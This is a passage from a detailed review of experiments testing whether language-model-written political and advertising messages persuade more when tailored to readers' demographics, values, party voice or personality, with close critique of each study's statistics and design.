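This result needs a new trial before anyone relies on it. Hackenburg and Margetts preregistered three questions, none of them about differences between groups of readers, and age was one of six traits they examined. With six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26 per cent. Older readers may also be easier to persuade with any message. A campaign would want to know whether tailored messages beat generic ones among older readers, and comparing older and younger readers of tailored messages doesn't show that.

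### Limits of the trial

The sample was balanced by sex but leaned liberal and Democratic. Hackenburg and Margetts note that people's prior attitudes could affect how far a message persuades them. The imbalance may matter more for tailoring, which can only help if different readers need different arguments. If GPT-4's generic messages already suit liberals, tailoring could mainly help conservatives, and the sample had few of them. The trial found no significant difference by party, which is somewhat reassuring, but having few Republicans also made such a difference harder to detect.

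Hackenburg and Margetts tested one model with one way of prompting it. They did not try fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples, or a prompt that lets the model ignore the profile when a general argument would be stronger. They also could not rule out that the model changed during the trial. Some researchers reported at the time that OpenAI had altered GPT-4 in ways that made it worse at certain tasks, which OpenAI denied. The software assigned people to both tailored and generic messages throughout the trial, so such a change would have affected both. It could have biased the comparison only if it made tailoring in particular worse.

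About 4 per cent of the people who entered the study left before answering the attitude questions, and the software did not record which group they were in. If one kind of message had led more people to leave, the groups would no longer be comparable. Hackenburg and Margetts calculated that this many departures could not have produced their results.

The analysis also departed from the preregistered plan by adjusting for party, ideology and political knowledge. Hackenburg and Margetts say that this made the estimates slightly more precise and left the aggregate results unchanged. The adjustment is reasonable, particularly because they had not measured attitudes beforehand, and party and ideology can partly stand in for them. However, they give this assurance only for the aggregate results. The result on NATO is close enough to the 5 per cent threshold that a choice like this might determine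 whether it is statistically significant.

### Whether the result is a lower bound

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest treating their finding as a lower bound on what language models can do with microtargeting, since stronger models or different methods might reveal an advantage that they did not find. They repeated the point four months later in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), a response to two researchers who favour psychological profiles. The reply also defended testing attributes that campaigns actually have. In the June Q&A, they had thought it unlikely that personality estimates or browsing history would help if basic facts did not, but by October they allowed that tailoring might need richer data than many people had expected.

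The lower bound is sensible as a claim about what is possible, because a campaign can use a better prompt if it finds one and otherwise keep the old one. But the advantage of tailoring is the difference between the effects of tailored and generic messages, and a stronger model may write better generic messages too. If a new model added 3 pp to the effect of both kinds of message, the difference would still be −1.37 pp.

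A real campaign could also get worse results than this trial. Participants described themselves, so their profiles were about as accurate as possible, while voter files contain mistakes and old information. If a quarter of a campaign's profiles were as wrong as those behind the falsely tailored messages, the average effect of its tailored messages would fall from 4.83 to about 4.4 percentage points, while its generic messages would be unaffected. Ordinary errors would reduce the effect less, because most wrong entries in a voter file appear alongside several correct ones.

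Later trials have used other models and kinds of profile. Argyle and colleagues also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* randomised whether newer models received participants' personal data, both for single messages and for conversations. The closest repeat of the three-way comparison was a German trial using GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, which Behl and Zarbock (2025) reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging*. Participants read arguments against their own positions on four issues, including nuclear power and a motorway speed limit. Average agreement afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 9, was 3.22 for generic messages, 3.05 for tailored ones and 2.95 for falsely tailored ones.

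That is the same order as in the American trial, and the difference between tailored and generic messages, about 2 percentage points on the full scale, was again not significant. With only 271 participants, Behl and Zarbock could easily have missed a modest advantage. They also built their profiles from people's political values, such as whether they put lower taxes ahead of a stronger welfare state, so their result doesn't show whether GPT-4o makes better use of demographic and party data than GPT-4 did.

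## Targeting by existing opinions, political values and partisan voice

A voter's age or party only indirectly indicates what the voter thinks about a particular policy. Three trials of written messages used information closer to the reader's politics. One used the reader's existing opinion on the issue, another used general political values, and the third had the model write in the voice of the reader's party.

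### Arguing against the reader's opinion

Argyle and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments in the United States in May 2024, in which GPT-4 wrote the messages. The first, with 1,862 participants, was about immigration. The second, with 1,819, was about whether government and parents should limit the political views and controversial topics that teachers bring into public schools. The samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They had about as many Republicans as Democrats, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts' sample leaned liberal.

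Participants answered the same three questions about the issue, such as whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, before and after reading the message. The software used the first answers to decide which side GPT-4 would argue, so someone who wanted fewer immigrants read a case for admitting more.

The software did this for both generic and tailored messages, so a campaign that copied the generic condition would still need to know each voter's opinion on the issue. The experiments measure what the rest of a voter's profile adds beyond that opinion.

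The rest of the profile covered age, gender, ethnicity, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, city and state, party and ideology. GPT-4 received all of it for every reader in the tailored group. Hackenburg and Margetts had given GPT-4 five attributes on average, and the reader's party only half the time. If tailoring failed in their trial because the profiles were sparse, it should have done better here.

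Tailored messages had no clear advantage over generic ones on either issue. All but one of the persuasive conditions moved attitudes towards the message by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points more than a control condition about board games. Slightly more than 300 people read each kind of message in each experiment. GPT-4 wrote differently when it had a profile, but its core arguments stayed much the same.

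Tappin and colleagues achieved a 70 per cent gain with targeted videos. For a generic message with an effect of 3 percentage points, a gain that large would add about 2 points, which is roughly the smallest difference that Argyle and colleagues say they could reliably detect.

The researchers' preregistered prediction ranked the four approaches from least to most persuasive: the generic message, the tailored message, a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case, and a "motivational interview" in which it drew out the reader's own reasons to reconsider. The arguing conversation did about as well as the two written messages, while the interview was often the weakest of the four and did not detectably change attitudes on immigration.

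Both kinds of message also made participants more willing to vote for a candidate who took the message's side. This effect was about as large as the effect on attitudes, again with no clear difference between the two kinds. The question described only the candidate's position on that issue. Real ballots usually also show the candidate's party, so the effect on actual votes would probably be smaller. Neither kind of written message significantly increased participants' respect for people who disagreed with them.

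#### Neutral readers and small subgroups

People with a neutral opinion have no position to argue against, so Argyle and colleagues planned to pick a side for them at random. Because of a programming error, all neutral participants in the immigration experiment received the liberal side, in favour of more immigration. The researchers corrected the error for the education experiment.

Neutral participants made up about 27 per cent of the immigration sample. Counting the control group, the error raised the share of participants assigned the liberal side from about 60 per cent to about 73 per cent. It affected the tailored and generic groups alike, so it couldn't have favoured either. But it left only 86 readers of tailored messages and 80 readers of generic ones with an argument for less immigration. If tailoring helps mainly when the argument is conservative, this experiment could easily have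 missed the effect.

Argyle and colleagues also split the results by participants' initial opinion and found no significant difference between conditions in any subgroup. They describe the pattern as strikingly homogeneous, which fits Coppock's argument that persuasion moves different groups in the same direction by about the same amount. On education, though, only 63 people with liberal views read a tailored message and 49 read a generic one, so the comparison could detect only a very large advantage for tailoring.

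Measuring attitudes twice has a possible drawback too, because some people may repeat their first answers to seem consistent. That would shrink the effects of both messages and any difference between them. Behl and Zarbock avoided this in their German trial by asking beforehand only whether people agreed or disagreed with each proposal, which made their estimates less precise.

### A profile of political values

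Behl and Zarbock left demographics out of the profile altogether. Participants placed themselves between two goods on four nine-point scales:

- low taxes or a stronger social safety net
- individual freedom or traditional values
- international cooperation or national sovereignty
- climate protection or living standards

GPT-4o first turned the four answers into a written profile of the person's ideology, policy positions, values and likely party sympathies, then used the profile to write an argument of about 200 words. The model therefore inferred much of the profile from four numbers. The researchers present the method as a way to avoid relying on self-reported and sensitive data, but participants still reported their own values, and a campaign would need a way to get those answers.

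The researchers inverted each person's profile to produce the falsely tailored messages. If they did this by reflecting each answer around the middle of the scale, an answer of 2 became 8, but an answer of 5 stayed the same. The false profile may therefore have been nearly accurate for people with moderate values.

Each of the 271 participants read four messages of the same kind, all arguing against their own position. The table shows their average agreement afterwards, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (fully). The last column converts the difference to percentage points of the full scale.

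| Topic | Generic | Tailored | Falsely tailored | Tailored minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 3.00 | 2.61 | 2.87 | −4.9 pp |
| Banning extremist parties | 3.61 | 3.69 | 3.08 | +1.0 pp |
| Lifting the limit on public debt | 3.50 | 3.63 | 3.27 | +1.6 pp |
| Motorway speed limit | 2.75 | 2.30 | 2.58 | −5.6 pp |
| All four | 3.22 | 3.05 | 2.95 | −2.1 pp |

The published P values make these differences look more certain than they are. Behl and Zarbock don't state whether their tests were one-sided, but they almost certainly were. A one-sided test counts chance differences in only one direction, which halves the usual P value. Participants also rated the quality of the arguments, and the averages for generic and tailored messages were nearly identical, at 4.69 and 4.68. The reported P value for that comparison is 0.4763, whereas a two-sided test would give about 0.95. None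 of the P values in the paper is above 0.5.

Doubling the p-values raises the one for the overall comparison of generic with tailored messages from 0.1264 to about 0.25. The p-value for the comparison of generic with falsely tailored messages, which the paper reports as significant at 0.0249, rises to almost exactly 0.05.

Even that may be too low. The P values imply a standard error of about 0.15 scale points for the overall difference, half the typical standard error for a single topic. Having four times as many independent participants would halve the standard error, but here the same people answered four times. If some participants were generally more open to persuasion than others, the real uncertainty is larger.

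If the implied standard error is correct, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of tailoring runs from about −6 to +1.5 percentage points. The trial therefore makes a large gain unlikely, but it is less informative about whether tailoring does harm.

#### Differences between topics

Behl and Zarbock conclude that the effect of tailoring depends on the topic, because tailored messages did best on two topics and worst on the other two. The evidence for this is weak when tailored messages are compared with generic ones. Given the standard errors implied by the P values, chance alone would produce differences between topics at least this large about a third of the time.

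The effect of the profile's accuracy seemed to depend on the topic. Tailored messages did better than falsely tailored ones by 0.61 points on banning parties but worse by 0.28 on the speed limit, and a spread this large across the four topics would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. Hackenburg and Margetts had also found that accuracy mattered much more on one issue, NATO, than on others.

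The direction is odd, though, because one of the four values, climate protection versus living standards, bears directly on a speed limit and on nuclear power. An accurate profile should have helped most on those topics, but it seemed to do the opposite.

One possible reason is that the messages argued against the reader's position. Suppose a driver who opposes a speed limit cares more about living standards than about the climate. An accurate profile would steer GPT-4o away from the climate arguments that supporters of a speed limit normally make, while an inverted profile would steer it towards them. If those arguments are the strongest ones, an accurate profile makes the message less persuasive. This is speculative, since neither reversal is significant by itself.

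The trial had no control group that read no message. Behl and Zarbock considered one unnecessary because earlier studies had shown that messages from language models persuade. But without one, the trial can't support their conclusion that even the generic messages were "highly persuasive", and readers who initially disagreed still disagreed on average afterward. The researchers also avoided emotional appeals and heated subjects such as migration for ethical reasons, though a campaign might use both.

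### Writing in the voice of the reader's party

A campaign could also keep the argument broadly the same and change who seems to be making it. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a "partisan American Democrat" or a "partisan American Republican". They also told it to pick arguments that such a person would find persuasive, without naming a party or revealing its supposed affiliation. For the generic messages, they gave GPT-4 only the position to argue and an instruction to pass as human.

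The researchers collected the data in late 2023 from 2,501 Republicans and 2,454 Democrats. Each participant outside the control group read three messages, on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. GPT-4 produced three texts for each combination of voice and position, and the software picked one of them to show each reader. A "match" means the voice belonged to the reader's own party, so the tailoring used only one fact about the reader, their party.

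This design has an advantage over the other trials because Democrats and Republicans read the same texts, and a text matched for one party is mismatched for the other. If the Republican texts were better written, the matched and mismatched averages would rise about equally. Comparing matched and mismatched voices therefore comes close to a direct test for a crossover between the parties.

The table shows the results in percentage points. Positive numbers favour the matched voice. (For messages against a position, Hackenburg and colleagues report the change in support for that position, so the table reverses the sign.)

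| The message argued that | Matched minus mismatched voice | Matched voice minus generic |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | +4.26 (P < 0.001) | +2.55 (P = 0.024) |
| Elections are not rigged | −0.55 (P = 0.693) | −2.44 (P = 0.086) |
| Deportations are a good solution | +1.21 (P = 0.371) | +1.48 (P = 0.307) |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.41 (P = 0.316) | −1.06 (P = 0.294) |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | −0.34 (P = 0.828) | −0.34 (P = 0.835) |
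| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | +3.69 (P < 0.001) | −0.33 (P = 0.841) |

The matched voice clearly beat the mismatched one on two of the six messages. On one of them, vaccine mandates, the matched voice did no better than a generic message, so the gap must come from the mismatched voice doing about 4 percentage points worse. Matching the voice therefore wouldn't help a campaign on this issue, since it could avoid that loss by not using a partisan voice at all.

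Only the claim that elections are rigged showed a sign of a real advantage over generic messages, and that result isn't statistically significant after the researchers' correction for testing six messages. They note that the effect for the opposite claim, that elections are not rigged, is similar in size, but it has the opposite sign, meaning the matched voice did worse than the generic one. The two results are poor evidence that a familiar voice helps in messages about elections.

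Averaged over all six messages, the matched voice did 1.1 pp better than the mismatched voice and almost exactly as well as the generic messages (a difference of −0.02 pp). The published P values imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.5 to +1.5 pp for the difference from the generic messages. That interval is fairly narrow, but it doesn't account for chance differences in the quality of the texts. There were only three texts for each voice and position, so one unusually good or bad text could shift the comparison with generic messages.

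Hackenburg and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with eight professional political consultants. GPT-4's generic messages were about 3 percentage points more persuasive than the consultants' when arguing for a position and 2.4 points more persuasive when arguing against one. The consultants were all Democrats, and GPT-4 did better only on right-leaning arguments. Even so, the comparison suggests that the messages in partisan voices were tested against strong generic messages.

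#### Whether readers noticed the voice

GPT-4's partisan role-play raised the share of readers who guessed the intended party by only about 6 percentage points. In the *Supplementary Materials for Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models*, 51.1 per cent of readers thought the author was a Democrat when GPT-4 wrote as one, compared with 44.8 per cent of those who read a generic message. For Republicans, the figures were 41.6 and 35.4 per cent.

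This weakens the trial as a test of whether people listen more to their own side. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4, when imitating party supporters, could misrepresent their beliefs or reduce them to a stereotype. The ban on party cues must also have made the partisan voices harder to recognise, and earlier research had found such cues to be persuasive. A campaign that openly wrote "as a fellow Republican" might do better than these messages.

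The supplement also contains the most favourable result for tailoring. Among Democrats, the Democratic voice was 3.7 percentage points more effective than the generic message at arguing that elections are rigged (P < 0.001). A familiar voice may help most when it makes a claim that the reader's party usually rejects, but this result covers only one subgroup and one claim. A new trial would need to test that explanation.

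#### Accurate and inaccurate tailoring in three trials

The role-play experiment is the third trial to include both a generic message and something like a falsely tailored one. The order of the average results is similar in all three.

| Trial | Accurate minus false | False minus generic | Accurate minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | +1.7 pp | −3.1 pp | −1.4 pp |
| Behl and Zarbock | +1.3 pp | −3.4 pp | −2.1 pp |
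| Hackenburg and colleagues | +1.1 pp | −1.1 pp | 0.0 pp |

None of the three differences in the first column is significant on its own. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise estimates, gives about 1.3 pp, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 2.5 pp. This average is rough because a wrong demographic profile, an inverted set of values and the other party's voice are different kinds of error, but it suggests that accurate information about the reader has a small effect. In these trials, that effect was no larger than the persuasive effect the messages lost by being written for a particular kind of person.

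### Related tasks and newer studies

Studies that report clearer gains often use a different comparison. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by El Baff and others in which language models took arguments judged ineffective and rewrote them to suit liberal or conservative worldviews. Readers rated the new versions significantly more effective than the originals. The models might have improved the arguments just as much by rewriting them for a general audience.

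*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports an advantage over generic text in a related task, replying to harmful posts online. A reply can address what someone has just written, which is probably a better guide to the argument needed than a list of the person's traits. Writers of campaign messages usually lack this information.

The three main trials of this kind all used GPT-4 or GPT-4o and covered only the United States and Germany. *AI meets politics* (2026) extends the research to 15 countries, with AI-generated messages targeted by political orientation, age or personality. Party systems and the meaning of "left" and "right" vary widely between countries, so a message that suits a voter's orientation in one country may not suit it in another. Ranking the three strategies against each other would not show whether any of them beats a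 generic message.

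## Targeting by personality and moral values

Psychologists have mostly profiled readers by personality or moral values. They measure these with a questionnaire and then test messages that suit the results. For personality they generally use the Big Five traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). For moral values they often use five "moral foundations" (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), which people weigh differently when they judge right and wrong.

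Studies of targeting by personality and moral values report more success than the trials with demographic and political profiles, but they usually run a different test. Most of them measure how much more persuasive people find tailored messages than falsely tailored ones. A campaign needs to know how much more a tailored message changes attitudes or votes than a generic message does.

### Climate speeches and product advertisements

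*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in total. The 297 participants in the last sub-study were recruited from three earlier ones, so they are counted twice and the total includes at most 1,491 different people.

The prompts were very short. For one pair of phone advertisements, the researchers asked GPT-3 to write for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and for someone "reserved and quiet". For the political messages, they asked ChatGPT for a short advertisement in favour of climate action that would suit people who care a lot about fairness, and likewise for the other four moral foundations. The fairness message was about the harm to poor communities, and the loyalty message was about protecting one's community and country. All participants read from this set of five messages,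 so ChatGPT didn't write a new one for each reader.

Three of the seven sub-studies used the climate speeches. The table shows how strongly readers' political ideology predicted their response to speeches on "liberal" foundations (care and fairness) as opposed to "conservative" ones (loyalty, authority and purity).

| Sub-study | Participants | Task | Effect on ratings | Effect on hypothetical donations |
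|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 | Divide 100 points among five speeches | β = 0.22 (P = 0.003) | Not measured |
| 3b | 196 | Rate five speeches one at a time | β = 0.18 (P = 0.018) | β = 0.24 (P = 0.002) |
| 3c | 320 | Rate one speech, on fairness or loyalty | β = 0.23 (P = 0.028) | β = 0.08 (P = 0.484) |

In sub-study 3b, readers who were one standard deviation more liberal had, on average, a 0.18 standard deviation stronger preference for the liberal speeches (β = 0.18). Ideology accounted for roughly 3 per cent of the variation in this preference between readers. The same difference in ideology corresponded to about $2 more, out of a possible $100, for a politician who used the liberal speeches.

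Sub-study 3c is the strictest of the three, because participants saw only one speech and had nothing to compare it with. The effect on ratings remained. The effect on donations was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval (−0.14 to 0.30) includes the estimate from sub-study 3b.

Matching speeches to people's moral foundations gave mixed results. In sub-study 2, people who valued fairness, authority or loyalty gave more points to the corresponding speech (β between 0.17 and 0.25), but valuing care or purity made no detectable difference.

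The remaining tests concerned iPhones, sneakers, exercise and a trip to Rome. Matching messages to people's openness or extraversion raised ratings in every test by Matz and colleagues, while matching by agreeableness did not raise them in any. Matching by conscientiousness raised ratings for phones but not for sneakers. Matching exercise messages to people's focus on gains or on avoiding losses had no significant effect. Of all 33 tests in the paper, 30 had results in the expected direction and 20 were significant.

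Only the last sub-study included generic messages, and it was about products. The researchers identified each participant's most extreme trait and had ChatGPT write two advertisements to suit it, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers. Participants also saw a generic advertisement for each product. Among the advertisements people saw first, the tailored one for Rome scored 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale, and people said they would pay $117 more for the trip. Neither difference was significant for the sneakers.

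The Rome result is evidence that writing for a personality trait can beat a generic text, though the tailored advertisements are longer than the generic one in the published examples, which could explain part of the difference. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip leaves more room for tailoring than a pair of shoes, since an advertisement can describe the nightlife to an extravert and wandering without a plan to a disorganised person. A message about a single policy may, like one about shoes, leave less room.

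### Political advertisements and openness

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky used British political advertisements and one personality trait, openness. People high in openness seek new experiences, while people low in it are more comfortable with what they know.

Studies 1a and 1b used existing political advertisements, not text written by a language model. The researchers picked ten from a set of 1,552 that had appeared on Facebook in the United Kingdom between December 2019 and December 2021, after a model from their earlier work had estimated how much each text would appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated all ten and filled in an openness questionnaire. The researchers then calculated the mismatch for each reader and advertisement as the distance between the reader's openness score and the advertisement's, in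 standard deviations.

For studies 2a and 2b, the researchers asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rephrase each advertisement twice, once for people high in openness and once for people low in it. According to the scoring model, GPT-3's two versions differed by only 0.07 standard deviations and ChatGPT's by 0.51. The researchers then selected the ten pairs with the largest differences from each model. The published statistics imply that they chose from about 870 pairs for GPT-3 and about 1,000 for ChatGPT, so the experiments tested unusually distinct rewrites.

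| Study | Advertisements | Participants | Change in rating (1–5) per standard deviation of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Original | 440 | −0.07 (P < 0.001) |
| 1b | Original | about 800 | −0.08 (P < 0.001) |
| 2a | Rewritten by GPT-3 | about 800 | −0.01 (P = 0.057) |
| 2b | Rewritten by ChatGPT | about 800 | −0.03 (P < 0.001) |

The effect of matching was less than half as large for the rewritten advertisements as for the originals. One likely reason is that the originals differed in subject as well as style, so open-minded readers may have preferred some of them because they agreed with the cause. Rewriting an advertisement keeps the cause fixed, so studies 2a and 2b are better evidence of what a language model adds. The model alone doesn't explain the improvement from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, because ChatGPT was also told to make the text slightly more persuasive without overselling.

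Simchon and colleagues had no generic condition, but their estimates allow a rough comparison with one. If a campaign sent everyone an advertisement of average openness, and openness followed a normal distribution, readers would be on average 0.8 standard deviations away from the advertisement. Ratings fell by 0.03 points per standard deviation of mismatch, so matching every reader perfectly would raise the mean rating by 0.024 points, or 0.6 per cent of the scale's range. With the steeper slope for the original advertisements, the gain would be 1.6 per cent. These figures assume that the penalty for mismatch is linear and that the generic advertisement is otherwise as good as the others.

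Their own figure of 2,490 people won over in every 100,000, which looks much more alarming, is based on treating someone as persuaded when their rating of an advertisement passes 3, the midpoint of the scale. That person may not have changed their opinion of anything but the advertisement.

#### Warning readers about the match

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested warnings as a possible defence against microtargeting. They recruited British participants from the top and bottom 30 per cent of openness scores and showed each of them 15 existing Facebook advertisements from the same pool, ten of which matched the participant's personality. Before half of the matching advertisements, a popup warned that the text appeared to suit the reader's personality and might be microtargeted.

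In three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants, readers rated matched advertisements 0.22, 0.15 and 0.17 points higher than mismatched ones on a five-point scale. The popup lowered ratings of matched advertisements by 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 points, and only the last reduction was significant. Carrella and colleagues concluded that all three reductions were practically equivalent to zero because they fell within 0.126 points of it.

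That band is wide compared with the advantage the popup was meant to remove. In the study with 669 participants, the popup removed more than a third of the advantage (0.063 of 0.171 points). So there is good evidence that warnings don't eliminate the advantage, but weaker evidence that they have no effect. Matz and colleagues also found no significant change when they told participants that an AI had written the phone advertisements for particular personalities. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some readers may even take a warning as confirmation that the advertisement is right for them.

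### From a matching effect to an advantage over generic messages

Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether matching made messages more persuasive or mismatching made them less so. An experiment on charitable giving shows how much this distinction matters. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had GPT-4.5 and human writers produce short social media posts for six cancer charities. Some posts were generic, some addressed the reader's own group by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some addressed a group with the opposite characteristics. Participants rated six posts and divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. The profiles were demographic rather than psychological, but unlike the personality studies, the experiment combined all three kinds of message with ratings and real payments.

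The table shows the results of their second study, with 642 participants.

| | Tailored | Generic | Falsely tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of GPT-4.5's posts (1–7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Rating of human writers' posts (1–7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |
| Share of bonus donated per post, all writers | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |

Readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts 0.38 points higher than its falsely tailored ones, a highly significant difference. But they rated the falsely tailored posts 0.39 points lower than the generic ones, so the tailored posts scored 0.01 points below the generic ones. In the first study, with 658 participants, readers also rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts about equally and the falsely tailored posts lower.

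The donation results favour tailoring more. In the second study, tailored posts raised 2.6 percentage points more of the bonus than generic ones (P = 0.010), although the first study had found no significant gain. The second result combines GPT-4.5's posts with those of amateur writers, who were addressing people like themselves and competing for a prize. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both studies, so it is unclear how much of the new gain was due to them.

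A matching effect can also appear when one message works best for nearly everyone. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) had GPT-4 write pairs of messages for people at opposite ends of a trait. In three studies, 618 Chinese participants compared the two messages on an 11-point scale. The first study covered flu vaccination and smartwatches. Matching worked for only one of its four combinations of trait and topic.

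GPT-4 had changed the content of the messages along with their style. Its smartwatch advertisement for traditional people listed health data, calls and payments, while the one for open, artistic people focused on self-expression and included little about what the watch does. In the second study, the researchers told GPT-4 to mention the same functions in both versions, and matching then had a significant effect in nearly every test. The effect was also significant in 16 of 18 tests on new topics such as bottled water and disaster relief.

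Even so, tailoring would often have been pointless. In the second study, participants overall preferred the vaccination message for people low in openness by about 0.42 standard deviations. The more open and less open halves of the sample differed by at most 0.45 standard deviations, so the more open half must also have preferred that message on average, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The matching effect was significant, but both halves preferred the same message. By the same arithmetic, introverts preferred the music festival advertisement that GPT-4 had written for extraverts.

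None of the climate sub-studies rules out the possibility that both liberals and conservatives liked the fairness speech best. A positive β shows only that liberals leaned further towards it than conservatives did.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports parity in personalisation, meaning that GPT-3.5's one-line phone advertisements for a given trait did about as well as human-written ones for the same trait. The study did not test a generic advertisement. People high in openness rated GPT-3.5's advertisement for open people higher than other participants did (4.14 against 3.71 out of 5). For neuroticism, the difference went the other way and was not significant. These comparisons are between different readers of the same advertisement, so the openness result could partly mean that open people rate advertisements more generously.

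### Whether ratings track attitudes

Simchon and colleagues defend their use of persuasiveness ratings by citing a meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007), which found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and measures of attitude or intention. It concluded that ratings are useful when developing messages and when actual effects are hard to measure.

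But this kind of correlation compares people, whereas choosing between tailored and generic messages requires comparing messages. Carrella and colleagues mention this objection. Suppose three people read message A, rate it 2, 3 and 4, and move by 2, 4 and 6 pp, respectively. Three others read message B, rate it 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and move by 1, 3 and 5 pp. Across all six people, the correlation between rating and movement is 0.83, about twice the one in the meta-analysis. Yet message B has a higher average rating than message A (3.5 against 3) and a smaller average effect (3 pp against 4 pp).

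In the second study of the charity experiment, ratings alone would not have shown the gain from tailoring. People tended to give more to the posts they rated higher, with a correlation of 0.38. But averaged over both kinds of writer, tailored and generic posts got almost the same ratings (4.73 and 4.67), and falsely tailored posts got the lowest. Tailored posts received the highest donations, while donations to generic and falsely tailored posts were almost the same.

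The opposite error is also possible. In Hackenburg and Margetts' trial, tailoring made messages more appealing to readers but did not increase their agreement with them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments on charity appeals in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

Ratings may overstate the effect of matching for political messages in particular, because someone who cares about fairness will probably find an argument from fairness convincing and may have accepted it long before reading it. A high rating would then reflect existing agreement. In the climate sub-studies, liberals were also more willing to donate regardless of which speech they read.

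Ratings probably do carry some information about which messages work. Carrella and colleagues cite a randomised study by Ma and others in which vaping-prevention advertisements that people rated as more effective also led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. Carrella and colleagues' own scale included whether readers liked the advertisement and would click on it, which may predict a message's effect better than a judgement of persuasiveness alone. But ratings are least reliable when the true differences between messages are small, and *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* concludes that differences between alternative versions of a message are usually small and vary a lot from case to case.

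### The exchange in PNAS

In October 2024, Teeny and Matz published a letter in PNAS about Hackenburg and Margetts' GPT-4 trial. According to Hackenburg and Margetts' reply, the letter argued that GPT-4 might not have tailored its messages enough, and that a null result was to be expected anyway because the trial used "simple sociodemographics" instead of "rich psychological characteristics".

Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first argument. Their own check had found that GPT-4 adapted its texts to the reader by a statistically significant but marginal amount. They also said they hadn't concluded that tailoring can't work. Stronger tailoring might help, but it could also do harm, as when GPT-4 wrote so much about artistry that it neglected the smartwatch.

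They called the second argument puzzling, since decades of political science had shown that party, ethnicity, age and gender shape people's attitudes, votes and receptivity to messages. Campaigns also hold this kind of data and rarely have psychological profiles. They also pointed out that they had measured attitudes in a large sample and tested many attributes, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited.

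Each of Matz and colleagues' messages addressed a single trait, and the prompt was often one sentence, so "rich" is an odd description of the profiles they used. They had meant to use complete personality profiles for the Rome and sneaker advertisements, but ChatGPT wrote a separate sentence for each trait, so they kept only the most extreme trait. The results in the table of climate sub-studies come from matching by political ideology, which was also one of the ten attributes in Hackenburg and Margetts' trial. The type of data therefore can't fully explain why one team found an effect and the other didn't. The two teams also used different comparison messages and measured different outcomes, and either difference could have produced the contrast in their results.

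Teeny and Matz make a reasonable point that the two trials gave the model different tasks. Matz and colleagues chose the moral argument themselves and told ChatGPT to make it. In the other trial, GPT-4 received a label such as "conservative" and had to predict which argument would appeal to that person. A psychological profile might make that prediction easier.

Campaigns have demographic data, which is a good reason to test it, but the reply gives no evidence that personality data would fail. The fact that party and age predict people's attitudes adds little support, because tailoring by these traits helps only if the more persuasive message differs by party or age.

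Teeny and Matz later proposed a framework for classifying such studies in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026). Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) lists the framework's four categories: how researchers gather personal information, what type they use, how they turn it into a message and how they deliver the message. It repeats the view that demographic data may be too broad, and says the common theme of existing research is that individualised messages do better than generic ones.

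That summary is too favourable to tailoring for political messages, because many of the supporting studies had no generic message. The four categories would help explain why tailoring works better in one study than in another, but they don't include the comparison message or the outcome. A study that compares tailored messages with mismatched ones and measures ratings could therefore share a category with a trial that compares them with generic ones and measures attitudes.

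Both sides of the exchange regard the 2024 null result as specific to one model, prompt and kind of profile. The exchange left open whether psychological profiles do better. A test would have to give a model measured personality traits, have it argue for a policy, include a generic message and measure attitudes. None of the studies by Matz, Simchon, Carrella, Meguellati or Xu and their colleagues did all of this. Behl and Zarbock came closest, but they used political values instead of personality traits.

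## Personalisation in conversation

A chatbot without a profile starts with no information about the person, but it can adapt its arguments once the person replies. A model that writes a single message without a profile can't do this, because it gets no reply before the message is written.

Suppose a campaign wants to win over a man who opposes a wind farm near his village. The voter file lists him as 61, conservative and religious, and a model might guess from this that he dislikes climate policy. A chatbot can ask him why he objects, and he may answer that he is worried about the noise. That answer is more useful for persuading him than the file, and the chatbot can get it without seeing the file.

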